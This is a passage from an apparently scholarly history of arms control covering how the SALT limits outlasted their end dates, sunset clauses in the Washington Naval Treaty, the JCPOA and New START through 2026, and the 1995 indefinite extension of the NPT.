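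Legally, this was very different from an extension. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 barred the government from taking on an obligation to limit its arms except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. Nixon had gone to both houses in 1972 for that reason, and a formal extension would have faced the same requirement. A statement of policy created no obligation, so the administration could make or drop one on its own. Warnke told the senators that the agreement had technically expired and that both sides were "tacitly" observing it.

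He did think such statements had some force. He argued that others can hold a government to a statement about its own conduct, but that a statement about its rival's conduct achieves nothing. The two statements of 1977 were of the first kind, and each government made its own in return for the other's, so both had a reason to keep their word as long as they wanted the restraint to continue.

Congress was consulted more often than it was asked to decide, and some members were unhappy about this. In the November hearing, Case reminded Warnke that they had disagreed over whether Congress should approve a temporary extension, and worried that proceeding without approval would set a bad precedent. Warnke answered that he saw no reason why Congress should not act on it. The issue was one of principle, since neither man wanted the limits to end. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee kept overseeing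 the agreement after it had lost legal force, and in September 1979 it questioned the American members of the consultative commission at a hearing on compliance with SALT I.

The statements also changed what happened if neither party acted. Under Article VIII, the limits would have expired in October 1977, but after the statements they continued until one party chose to end them. The new condition, that talks be under way, had no end date, and two governments that disagree can keep talking almost indefinitely. The five-year agreement therefore became open-ended without anyone having to propose the change.

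### SALT II and its end dates

The negotiators set different time limits for different parts of SALT II. In May 1977, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Vance suggested a two-year interim agreement, a treaty lasting until 1985 and a statement of principles for SALT III. The interim agreement became a protocol, which the two sides discussed as a three-year arrangement. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, the protocol was to end on 31 December 1981 and the treaty on 31 December 1985.

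The two sides put the issues they could not settle into the protocol, which barred the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers and of longer-range cruise missiles based on land or at sea. Senator Paul Sarbanes asked Warnke whether the United States would be under pressure to keep these limits after the protocol expired, because departing from them would look like restarting the arms race. Warnke did not expect a problem. He said the protocol would allow time to study the weapons and consult allies, and would keep the cruise missiles available to trade in SALT III. Brown also argued for accepting the limits because the missiles would not be ready for deployment during the protocol's three years anyway.

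Sarbanes's worry was reasonable, but it did not come true. The protocol's expiration date passed, and from 1983 the United States deployed ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. This is only a limited test of whether temporary limits last, since SALT II never took effect, but it suggests that an expired limit does little to restrain a government that has a new weapon ready and wants to deploy it.

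The limits in the SALT II treaty itself lasted longer. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers at first, falling to 2,250. The ceiling of 1,320 now covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as missiles with MIRVs. Nineteen senators signed a letter setting out serious concerns. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the treaty. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, he and Brezhnev nevertheless each undertook to comply as long as the other did.

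Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II but kept to it in office. In May 1982 he said that the United States would do nothing to "undercut" the existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The pledge covered both the expired SALT I freeze and the unratified SALT II treaty. Critics disliked it from the start. A 1985 paper in the digital library PolicyArchive noted that SALT II would have expired at the end of that year even if the Senate had approved it, and argued that Reagan could hardly urge compliance while Moscow was violating important provisions. In June 1985 Reagan still chose to continue the policy, and the United States retired a missile submarine to stay under a ceiling. The United States kept observing the limits after the treaty's end date passed that December.

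On 27 May 1986, fourteen years and a day after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement, Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. He blamed Soviet violations. He also said he would retire two older submarines as a new one entered service, which kept the United States within the limits for a few more months. In late November the air force fielded its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, taking the American total past the SALT limit of 1,320.

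### Why the limits lasted, and why they stopped

The simplest explanation for the agreements' survival is that they required few sacrifices. The Interim Agreement froze the United States at a level it had no plans to exceed. Vance told the senators that under SALT II the country would have to give up little except bombers already in storage. Time's *Vance and Gromyko "work on the last details of an arms pact"* reported that the Pentagon could add weapons under the draft, because it had about 2,150 against a limit of 2,250. The Soviet Union would have to scrap around 300, though it could meet part of this with ageing bombers and rockets.

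Even a limit that demands little of a country is worth keeping only if it restrains the other side. Without SALT II, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have more than 3,000 missiles and bombers by 1985. Sarbanes objected that the comparison was unfair, because the United States would build too. Warnke conceded this, but said that Soviet forces would grow by about half during a period when American forces hardly grew, because only the Soviet Union had programmes under way. The estimate of 3,000 may be high, since officials defending a treaty have reason to make the alternative look bad. Their argument about timing is more convincing. It implied that a lapse would at first have favoured Moscow, which gave Washington a strong motive to avoid one in 1977. The Soviet leadership feared unlimited American cruise missiles, which Gromyko told Carter the United States could turn out "like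 pancakes" once it had tested them.

Informality explains the arrangement's form better than how long it lasted. The July 1977 discussion leaves little doubt that Carter's officials wanted to avoid a vote, and after 1980 a vote on SALT II would have been hopeless. If the limits had needed formal consent, they would very likely have ended earlier. But a president could end the commitment with a statement as easily as he could renew it, so some other reason must explain why four American presidents and several Soviet leaders kept observing some of these limits.

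The way the limits ended fits fairly well with the explanation that they lasted because keeping them required little sacrifice. Reagan's administration complained of Soviet violations before 1986 but stayed within the limits anyway. It abandoned them when the bomber programme was about to reach the ceiling. But the United States had already made some sacrifice to comply, retiring a submarine in 1985. The complaints also mattered politically, because the American pledge had always depended on Soviet restraint, and they gave Reagan a public reason to withdraw it. Most likely the complaints made his decision easy to defend, and the approaching ceiling determined when he took it.

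### The submarines of Britain and France

Britain and France had their own missile submarines but took no part in the 1972 negotiations. On 17 May the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, nonetheless stated that the Soviet Union agreed to the United States and its NATO allies having a combined total of up to 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines and 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies expanded their fleets beyond the submarines already in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would claim the right to add the same number of its own.

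Semenov cited the allied submarines to justify a higher Soviet limit. He said that even 62 submarines only partly made up for the imbalance, and he wanted the follow-on talks to cover American submarine bases abroad as well. Smith replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept these arguments. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing.

The Soviet claim bound nobody. Britain and France had promised nothing, and the two superpowers recorded their disagreement without resolving it. But if Washington had accepted the claim, each new British or French submarine would have entitled Moscow to another, and the Americans would have had a motive to discourage their allies from building. Two powers can limit a third in this way without its signature, by making their own limits depend on what it builds.

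The allies' interests kept coming up. Moscow also wanted to count American aircraft based within reach of the Soviet Union. Warnke said in autumn 1977 that the Americans had so far kept such systems out of SALT, but he was not sure how many more times they could do so. That same autumn, Carter told Gromyko that deep cuts after SALT III would depend on China and France not building up on a large scale. China and France, which were not in the talks, could thus become a reason for the United States and the Soviet Union to postpone those cuts.

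### Whether the freeze entrenched anything

The Soviet Union accepted equal totals in 1974 and never regained the numerical advantage it had under SALT I. This is some evidence that Article VII worked, although Jackson's pressure probably did more.

One inequality did survive. By 1977 the Soviet Union had 308 modern heavy missiles, and the United States had no equivalent. Carter told Gromyko that he would drop his demands on these missiles. He said he had to accept that the Soviet Union could keep all 308 and the United States could have none, because the Interim Agreement had provided for it. Article VII was meant to rule out this sort of argument.

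Gromyko instead said that the figure was part of a bargain at Vladivostok, in which the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on heavy missiles and the United States did not have to dismantle what the English translation calls "mobile ground-based systems". He almost certainly meant the American forces stationed near Soviet territory. The two accounts can both be partly true. The freeze had fixed the number of heavy missiles, and later bargaining started from that number. Undoing it would have meant persuading the Soviet Union to destroy new and valuable missiles, while equal totals required it to give up only several hundred weapons, many of them old.

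The agreement affected other countries less than the word "duopoly" suggests. The two powers mentioned their obligations under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the preamble, but they offered other countries no benefit, vote or date for joining. They also did not stop others from building, and Britain, France and China went on developing their forces while the freeze lasted. Other countries could complain that the two powers, which had the largest arsenals, kept adding warheads despite the limit on launchers, but the Interim Agreement contained no clause they could enforce.

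## Sunset clauses: what happens on the expiry date

A sunset clause ends an agreement, or one of its limits, on a set date unless the parties act. Its effect depends on who must act and what happens if nobody does. The SALT I freeze outlasted its end date because the two governments had only to announce that they would continue it. Other agreements have been harder to keep going past their end dates. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 continued until a party gave notice, the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expired one at a time, and New START ended on its expiry date. In each of these three cases, at least one government was content to let the date arrive while others tried to postpone it.

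### Why states set time limits

A state that cannot tell how the gains from an agreement will be divided may refuse to sign a permanent one. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this problem formally. In the model, the parties know that cooperation is worthwhile but learn who benefits most only as the agreement operates. They can therefore sign for a limited term and renegotiate the division when the term ends. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more a limited term appeals to them.

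Two things make a limited term less attractive. Renegotiating takes time and political effort, and if it takes too much, the parties do better to keep the original terms. The second is what Koremenos calls noise, meaning changes in results that the agreement did not cause. When there is a lot of noise, a state learns little from experience about how the agreement affects it, so it gains less from a chance to revise the terms.

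Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states can gain a combined 100 a year by cooperating for twenty years. Each expects 50, but one will get 70 and the other 30, and neither knows in advance which. Either could get 40 a year alone. If the terms can never change, the state with 30 does better by leaving, and the agreement collapses. Under a five-year term, that state gets 10 a year less than it would alone, a total loss of 50. If a new agreement then gives each side 50, it gets 10 a year more than it would alone for the remaining fifteen years, a total gain of 150. Ignoring discounting, it will stay as long as it loses less than 100 from renegotiating.

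The state that was getting 70 accepts the new division because the old one has expired, and it would otherwise get only 40.

The example assumes that both states could still get 40 alone when the five years are up. If the favoured state had used those years to raise its own alternative to 60, it would accept nothing less than 60, and its partner would get at most 40. The weaker state would then have accepted five bad years and got nothing in return, so an end date doesn't remove the commitment problem. Koremenos addressed changes in bargaining power in a separate 2002 article on coffee. The 2001 model fits states that do not know which of them will benefit more, whereas the leaders and outsiders of an arms control agreement usually have a fair idea.

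Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a fixed term as insurance against events that change an agreement's value after signing. Fixed terms are common in treaties, as Helfer noted, but more so in some fields than in others. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of *The Continent of International Law* (2016), reports that just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones in the book's random sample have a finite duration. Koremenos points out that this fits badly with the usual view among scholars of international relations that states make promises credible by tying their own hands. She answers that a state may be more reliable if it knows it will get a chance to revise the terms.

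A fixed term can also make an agreement quicker to reach, since states bargain harder over provisions they will have to live with for decades. But many fixed-term agreements are followed by another, or by a whole series, so the expiry date becomes a time to renegotiate. Arms control is different because the parties can rarely return to their earlier position. A state that has scrapped its battleships or closed its enrichment plants cannot quickly restore them when the agreement expires.

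### The Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's notice

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to stop a race in battleships. The treaty let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, the largest warships, while Japan could have 315,000 and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, thought a lower limit could suit Japan because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also obtained a US promise not to strengthen American bases in Guam and the Philippines.

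Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. A party that wanted it to end on that date had to give notice two years ahead. If none did, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, which then had to meet in conference within a year.

The default therefore favoured the treaty, but only slightly. If Japan had missed the deadline by a month, it would have been bound for just one more month. The clause mattered more because it guaranteed two years' warning.

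In talks in London in autumn 1934, Japan, whose navy wanted equality, asked for a common upper limit for the largest fleets. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan gave notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline. Time reported the next week that the whole world had long expected the notice, and that the commander of the American fleet had announced grand manoeuvres the night before.

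The parties had planned to replace the treaty when it expired. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which added limits on smaller warships, had the same end date, and its signatories agreed to meet in 1935 to frame a replacement. They also agreed that the 1930 terms would not prejudice the position anyone took there, much as the two superpowers did in Article VII of SALT I. The conference opened on time in December 1935, but Japan walked out in January. Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of warships but not their number. It was to last until the end of 1942, but the Second World War broke out first.

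In the short run Japan gained as the date approached, because it had built close to its allowance while the United States had left much of its allowance unused. But all the main navies used the notice period to prepare. The Japanese naval staff asked for designs for a giant battleship in October 1934, before the government gave notice, and builders started work on the ship, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. It was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Britain started two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so.

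The end of the treaty hurt Japan in the long run, because the limits had restrained the United States, which had far greater industry. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. Japan had used the exit clause to escape an unequal ratio and ended up with a worse one. Its naval leaders had come to see the lower figure as an insult, so they may have wanted to leave regardless of the ratio that would follow.

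### The Iran deal's staged limits

Iran agreed in July 2015 to restrict its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It replaced an interim deal of 2013, and the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The parties set no single end date and let different restrictions lapse at different times:

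| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The UN ban on arms sales to and from Iran |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's missile work, and remaining European nuclear sanctions |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231 itself, including the power to restore UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 older centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant |
| January 2031 | The caps on enrichment, at 3.67 percent purity and a stockpile of 300 kilograms |

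Staging the dates kept the limits from all expiring at once, but it also rewarded Iran for waiting, because each expiry gave it something it wanted. Critics in the United States and Israel objected that Iran could comply for fifteen years and then lawfully expand its nuclear program. President Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year Iran would need almost no time to make enough material for a bomb. When President Trump left the deal in May 2018, he cited the sunset provisions as one of his reasons.

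The "snapback" was meant to deal with cheating before the expiry dates. Any participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Ordinarily Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran, but under the snapback a veto by Britain, France or the United States was enough to bring the old ones back.

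Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after Trump left the JCPOA, then began to exceed them in July 2019. From April 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 percent. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members held that it had given up the right by leaving. In October 2023 the European governments kept sanctions they were due to lift, citing Iran's breaches. So neither Iran nor its opponents let the dates take effect as written, and nobody learned whether Iran would have used the later ones to break out lawfully. The JCPOA is better evidence about what happens when a major party leaves early than about what happens when limits expire.

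The snapback itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August rather than lose the power to do so. They offered to postpone the expiry if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks with Washington, but the governments did not reach a deal, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The three countries might have held the power in reserve if it had lasted longer. When the power to impose a penalty has an end date, its holders have a strong reason to use it just before it expires, even if that wrecks talks under way.

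Some governments still dispute the result. Iran's UN mission maintains that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions ended on 18 October 2025, as Sputnik Iran (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported in June. Russia calls the snapback illegal. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that eleven Council members voted in September to extend a panel of experts on the sanctions, but the two countries vetoed the proposal. The Council had authorised the panel a year earlier, but Council members never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed.

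Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they were able to keep the Council from monitoring them. France suggested that it might set up a monitoring team with Germany, Britain and the United States. A default rule can settle in advance what the law will be, but states have to cooperate anew every year to enforce it. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, last put at 440.9 kilograms, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

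The snapback also let any permanent member keep the restored sanctions in place, because lifting them would take a Council resolution that it could veto. Iran faced this problem in June 2026, when it signed a wartime memorandum with the United States that opened sixty days of talks. As Arab News explained in *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026), the economic relief Iran wanted depended on a deeply divided Council. By September the war was in stalemate.

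Some countries outside the deal saw its end date as a danger and did not want its limits to lapse. Israel and the Gulf monarchies were closest to Iran's nuclear programme but had no seat in the negotiations. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined Western governments in asking every UN member to apply the restored sanctions.

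### New START's last year

From 2018, New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried and failed to bring China into the talks. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, the Biden administration and Russia agreed to extend it for the full five years allowed.

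New START was already failing before its extension ran out. Russia suspended it in February 2023, blaming hostile American policy, though both sides said they would still respect the numerical limits. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. American officials judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may briefly have gone slightly over it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

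On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep the central limits for one more year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer resembled the parallel statements that had kept SALT I's limits in place after it expired. It included no verification. An analysis published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, described it as a continuation of the previous three years, with no inspections or data exchange but also no build-up.

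Washington never formally replied. Trump said at first that the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times* "If it expires, it expires" and said he would make a better agreement, probably including other countries (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The day before the expiry, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026). On 5 February Trump publicly rejected an extension and called for a "new, improved and modernized" treaty (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

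Russia's position after that date was ambiguous, probably on purpose. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued that day, said that neither side was bound any longer. Six days later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) says that the Kremlin confirmed discussing the reported six-month deal in Abu Dhabi, but American officials did not confirm the discussion. The United States says it proposed strategic stability talks among several countries, but it has not promised to keep the old limits. Since neither side exchanges data or admits inspectors, other countries can no longer check from treaty records whether either arsenal has passed 1,550 deployed warheads.

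Both sides could exceed the limits fairly quickly because the treaty limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. Each American Minuteman III missile carries one warhead but was designed for three, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to meet the limits. It barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to end. On 6 February the State Department's senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, said that the president could draw on the country's non-deployed weapons if he chose.

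Two days before the expiry, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia could at first load warheads faster than the United States, and that another year of limits would give the United States time to prepare. If she was right, the Trump administration turned down a delay that would have helped it. DiNanno's speech suggests why. He complained that the treaty left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about the growth of China's arsenal, so in his view rivals gained with every extra year under the old limits.

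China had the most comfortable position. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. In February, China's ambassador for disarmament refused to join negotiations and, in the same speech, urged Washington to accept the Russian offer. Whatever its other motives, China clearly stood to benefit from a cap on the two largest arsenals that left it free to build.

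By August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It had no timetable, and Putin said that it set no ambitious goals, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Xi did not repeat China's old condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. But Trump said that morning that China, when asked to stop building, had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

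| | Washington Naval Treaty | JCPOA | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acted | The treaty continued | Each limit ended on its own date | The treaty ended |
| Who was content to see the date arrive | Japan | Iran | The Trump administration |
| Preparations to exceed the limits | Japanese battleship designs from 1934 | Iranian enrichment to 60 percent from 2021, after the United States had left | American money to reopen submarine tubes |
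| Result | Ended on the first possible date, then a naval race | UN sanctions returned before most nuclear limits lapsed | Lapsed, with no successor by December 2026 |

### Whom an expiry date protects

The argument for sunset clauses, as the example of North and South illustrated, is that the stronger state must win the weaker one's consent to keep the terms after they expire. Knowing this, the stronger state also has some reason to treat the weaker one well in the meantime. Koremenos's model supports the first claim, provided that both sides still have roughly the same alternatives as when they signed.

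Japan's experience shows the limits of the protection. Expiry gave Japan the right to demand equality, and it did so, but it could not make the others agree. It could build weapons, but its rivals could build more. South faces the same difficulty when North can build faster.

Opponents argue that under a sunset clause, fear of a lapse leads parties to keep the existing terms. As the deadline approaches, they compare the old deal with having no limits at all rather than with a better deal, and if they all fear an arms race, they renew the same terms. Negotiators who want a broader agreement have to reach it before the expiry date, and leaders can stall until then.

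The 2021 extension of New START is a good example of the pressure an expiry date creates. The United States had spent a year trying to widen the treaty, then renewed it unchanged two days before it was due to expire. In 2026 the pressure was visible again, this time from people who had no power to decide. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* asked both governments to keep the old limits, and Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions against enlarging the deployed arsenal. China, which the treaty had never bound, also wanted it continued.

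Yet Japan in 1934 and the United States in 2026 both chose to let the old limits lapse, despite a likely arms race, because each thought the limits favoured its rivals. The objection seems to hold when both leading states fear the lapse, and to fail when one of them expects to do well without limits. This is not a firm rule, since there are only a handful of cases and domestic politics mattered in all of them.

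Another example with invented numbers shows how the position of outsiders differs from that of the leaders. Two leaders can renew a closed deal, replace it with an open one, or let it lapse, which leads to a race.

| Outcome | Worth to each leader | Worth to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Closed deal renewed | 10 | 3 |
| Open deal | 7 | 6 |
| Arms race | 2 | 1 |

If the two leaders can renew on their own, they choose the closed deal. Giving the outsider a vote on the renewal does not help it much, because it gets 3 from the closed deal and only 1 if the agreement lapses, so it will vote for the closed deal. The leaders could even cut its share to 2 and still win its vote. If the outsider could instead build for itself and expected 4 from a race, the leaders would have to offer it at least 4, but not the full 6. An expiry date improves an outsider's terms only if renewal requires its consent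 and it can tolerate a lapse better than the leaders can.

### What an end date can do for outsiders

After a sunset date, the leaders can no longer claim a legal right to the old arrangement, and if they want to keep it they must do so openly. Putin's offer, and Washington's failure to answer it, gave other governments and legislators a definite issue to argue about for four months. When outsiders are parties with duties, expiry also frees them from those duties, which gives them leverage. China never had this kind of leverage over New START because it had no obligations under the treaty, and its leverage came from its own arsenal.

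The length of warning matters more to outsiders than the drafters of sunset clauses usually allow for. Japan's notice gave every navy two years' warning. New START's parties had known its final date since 2021, and the snapback took thirty days. A long warning is useful mainly to states that can act on it. European governments could see the end of New START coming but had no vote on it. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) argues that the lapse could further weaken the credibility of the American nuclear protection they depend on.

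An end date does not produce a successor agreement either. The naval powers had a duty to meet in 1935, and they did, but no clause could stop Japan from leaving the talks.

The Shenzhen meeting brought China, which has the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, into talks that had previously involved only the United States and Russia. The expiry may have helped, since it left those two with no bilateral agreement to fall back on. But Britain and France, which have smaller arsenals and are also recognised as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, did not take part.

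## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required its members to hold a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long it would continue. At that conference, in 1995, they extended it indefinitely. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had campaigned hard for this result, and more than a hundred governments without nuclear weapons formally endorsed it. Many others accepted it reluctantly in exchange for a set of promises.

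### The bargain of 1968

The five states that kept their nuclear weapons were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by all parties, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

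As in the Baruch Plan, the countries without nuclear weapons had to act first. They renounced the weapons on the day they joined, and inspectors could check that they kept their word. Article VI contains no deadline, and the treaty appoints nobody to judge whether the negotiations are serious, so a nuclear power could claim for decades that it was complying. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, later described the division into two classes as the treaty's "Achilles Heel". *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell 2005), which he wrote with a UN colleague, argues that other countries would never accept as legitimate a world permanently split into an "upstairs" and a "downstairs".

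### Why the treaty had a time limit

Neither superpower wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have an end date. The political scientist Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes an American draft of 1965 and a Soviet one of 1967 that would both have run indefinitely. In a background paper of February 1967, American officials predicted that states without nuclear weapons would resist a permanent treaty that did not oblige the nuclear powers to halt the arms race by any particular time. They hoped to satisfy them with a review conference after five years, where the states could ask the nuclear powers to show that the treaty was more than "a step to preserve nuclear monopoly".

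Several European governments, most of them American allies, wanted more than that. A West German official told the Americans that the treaty might prevent German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland, which was neutral, could hardly conceive of a permanent commitment in such a fast-changing field. It also said that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers made no progress on limiting arms. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst when conditions changed.

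Italy proposed a term of unspecified length, after which the treaty would renew itself for the same period. Any state could leave at the end of a term with six months' notice. The Soviet Union opposed making it so easy to leave, and the superpowers' joint draft set a single term of twenty-five years instead. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations, thought they chose the figure because the nuclear era was then barely twenty-five years old. Germany preferred five to ten years. Italy tried to restore its exit clause, and the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent an agitated note to his Italian counterpart. Italy eventually voted for the treaty.

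The loss of the Italian exit clause mattered more than the number of years. Under Italy's proposal, each government could have decided for itself whether to leave at the end of every term. Article X(2) instead had the members decide as a group, once, by majority vote. An outvoted state would stay bound unless it invoked the withdrawal clause.

### The options in 1995

The options in Article X(2) were to continue the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods", and did not include simple expiry. The treaty had 178 parties at the time, so a decision needed 90 votes regardless of how many delegations attended.

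The treaty could still expire indirectly. If the conference chose a single fixed period, the treaty would end with that period, because Article X(2) provides for only one extension decision. Venezuela wanted to extend the treaty for twenty-five years and then hold another extension conference, but critics objected that the treaty gave no authority for a second one. The conference could avoid this problem by approving a series of periods in advance, since the article also refers to "periods" in the plural. Onderco distinguishes "red-light" and "green-light" versions of this rolling extension.

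| Proposal | Supporters | What would happen at a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Canada, for 103 states and eventually 111 | There is no later date |
| Indefinite extension with a list of goals | Mexico | There is no later date |
| Automatic 25-year periods ("red light") | Indonesia and ten others, eventually 14 in all | The treaty continues unless a majority votes to stop it |
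| 25-year periods that each need approval ("green light") | South Africa's diplomats, before the conference | The treaty ends unless a majority votes to continue it |
| One fixed period | Nigeria, before it joined Indonesia | The treaty ends |

The two rolling versions have opposite default rules. With 178 parties, 89 governments could end a green-light treaty by voting no, abstaining or not attending, whereas ending a red-light treaty would take 90 votes against it. Indonesia's group chose the red-light version, so its draft was closer to permanence than its twenty-five-year periods suggest. Mexico's draft came closest to a conditional extension, but the conference would only have urged the nuclear powers to pursue the listed goals, and the treaty would have continued even if those powers ignored them.

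### The campaign for votes

Few experts in the early 1990s expected an indefinite extension. In Arms Control Wonk's podcast interview *Networked Nonproliferation with Michal Onderco* (2022), Onderco says diplomats and intelligence analysts broadly agreed that most countries opposed it. The United States, Britain, France and Russia set out to win support for it, and their envoys visited almost every member.

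The nuclear-weapon states made some concessions before the conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a loose group of over a hundred mostly developing countries, had demanded a complete ban on nuclear tests at every earlier review of the treaty, and talks on a ban were now under way in Geneva. The United States dropped its demand for a clause letting states leave the ban after ten years, and Britain and France stopped asking for a right to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984, on protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack. Dhanapala saw little movement on anything else and called the nuclear-weapon states' approach a "lowest cost strategy".

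By late January, Canada had judged that fewer than ninety states supported indefinite extension and that support was growing too slowly. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, report that Canada listed 74 governments to lobby in March and April, with 27 leaning towards indefinite extension, 19 leaning against it and 28 undecided. Tariq Rauf served on the Canadian delegation, and Rebecca Johnson followed the conference for a disarmament group. NonPro Archive's *The NPT Extension Conference* (2023) summarises an assessment from the time that also described the outcome as uncertain, because undecided states might favour one of the alternatives.

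Some of the lobbying was heavy-handed. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador for disarmament, admitted afterwards that "of course pressure was applied". Rauf and Johnson think the repeated lobbying annoyed several governments that had already decided, for their own reasons, to support permanent extension.

South Africa was probably the most important country to change its position. Both camps respected it because it had destroyed its own nuclear weapons and recently ended apartheid. Its diplomats opposed indefinite extension (Onderco and Van Wyk 2019, *Birth of a norm champion*), and the ruling party wanted a single short extension. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled both after meeting US Vice President Al Gore in late February 1995. Onderco says in the interview that Mbeki thought supporting the American position would raise South Africa's standing with the West. According to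 witnesses Onderco cites, President Clinton told Mbeki that the extension was his top foreign policy priority.

### Four weeks in New York

The conference opened on 17 April with 175 of the 178 parties present. About eighty of the 116 delegations that spoke in the general debate supported indefinite extension in some form. Dhanapala concluded from private meetings that many of these governments also wanted much more done about disarmament. On 19 April the South African foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, proposed a way to combine the two aims. South Africa would support indefinite extension in principle, and the conference would adopt a set of principles as a "yardstick" for progress and strengthen the regular reviews. Jean Du Preez, in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, credits the diplomat Peter Goosen with the vision behind his country's role.

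The Non-Aligned countries were numerous enough to block an indefinite extension, but they had not agreed on an alternative. Egypt and other Arab states were mainly concerned about Israel, which had not joined the treaty and had nuclear facilities outside international inspection. Non-Aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April to seek a common position. Benin and South Africa argued for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without agreement. Thomas Graham, by then a senior member of the American delegation, later wrote that no option could have succeeded against coordinated Non-Aligned opposition.

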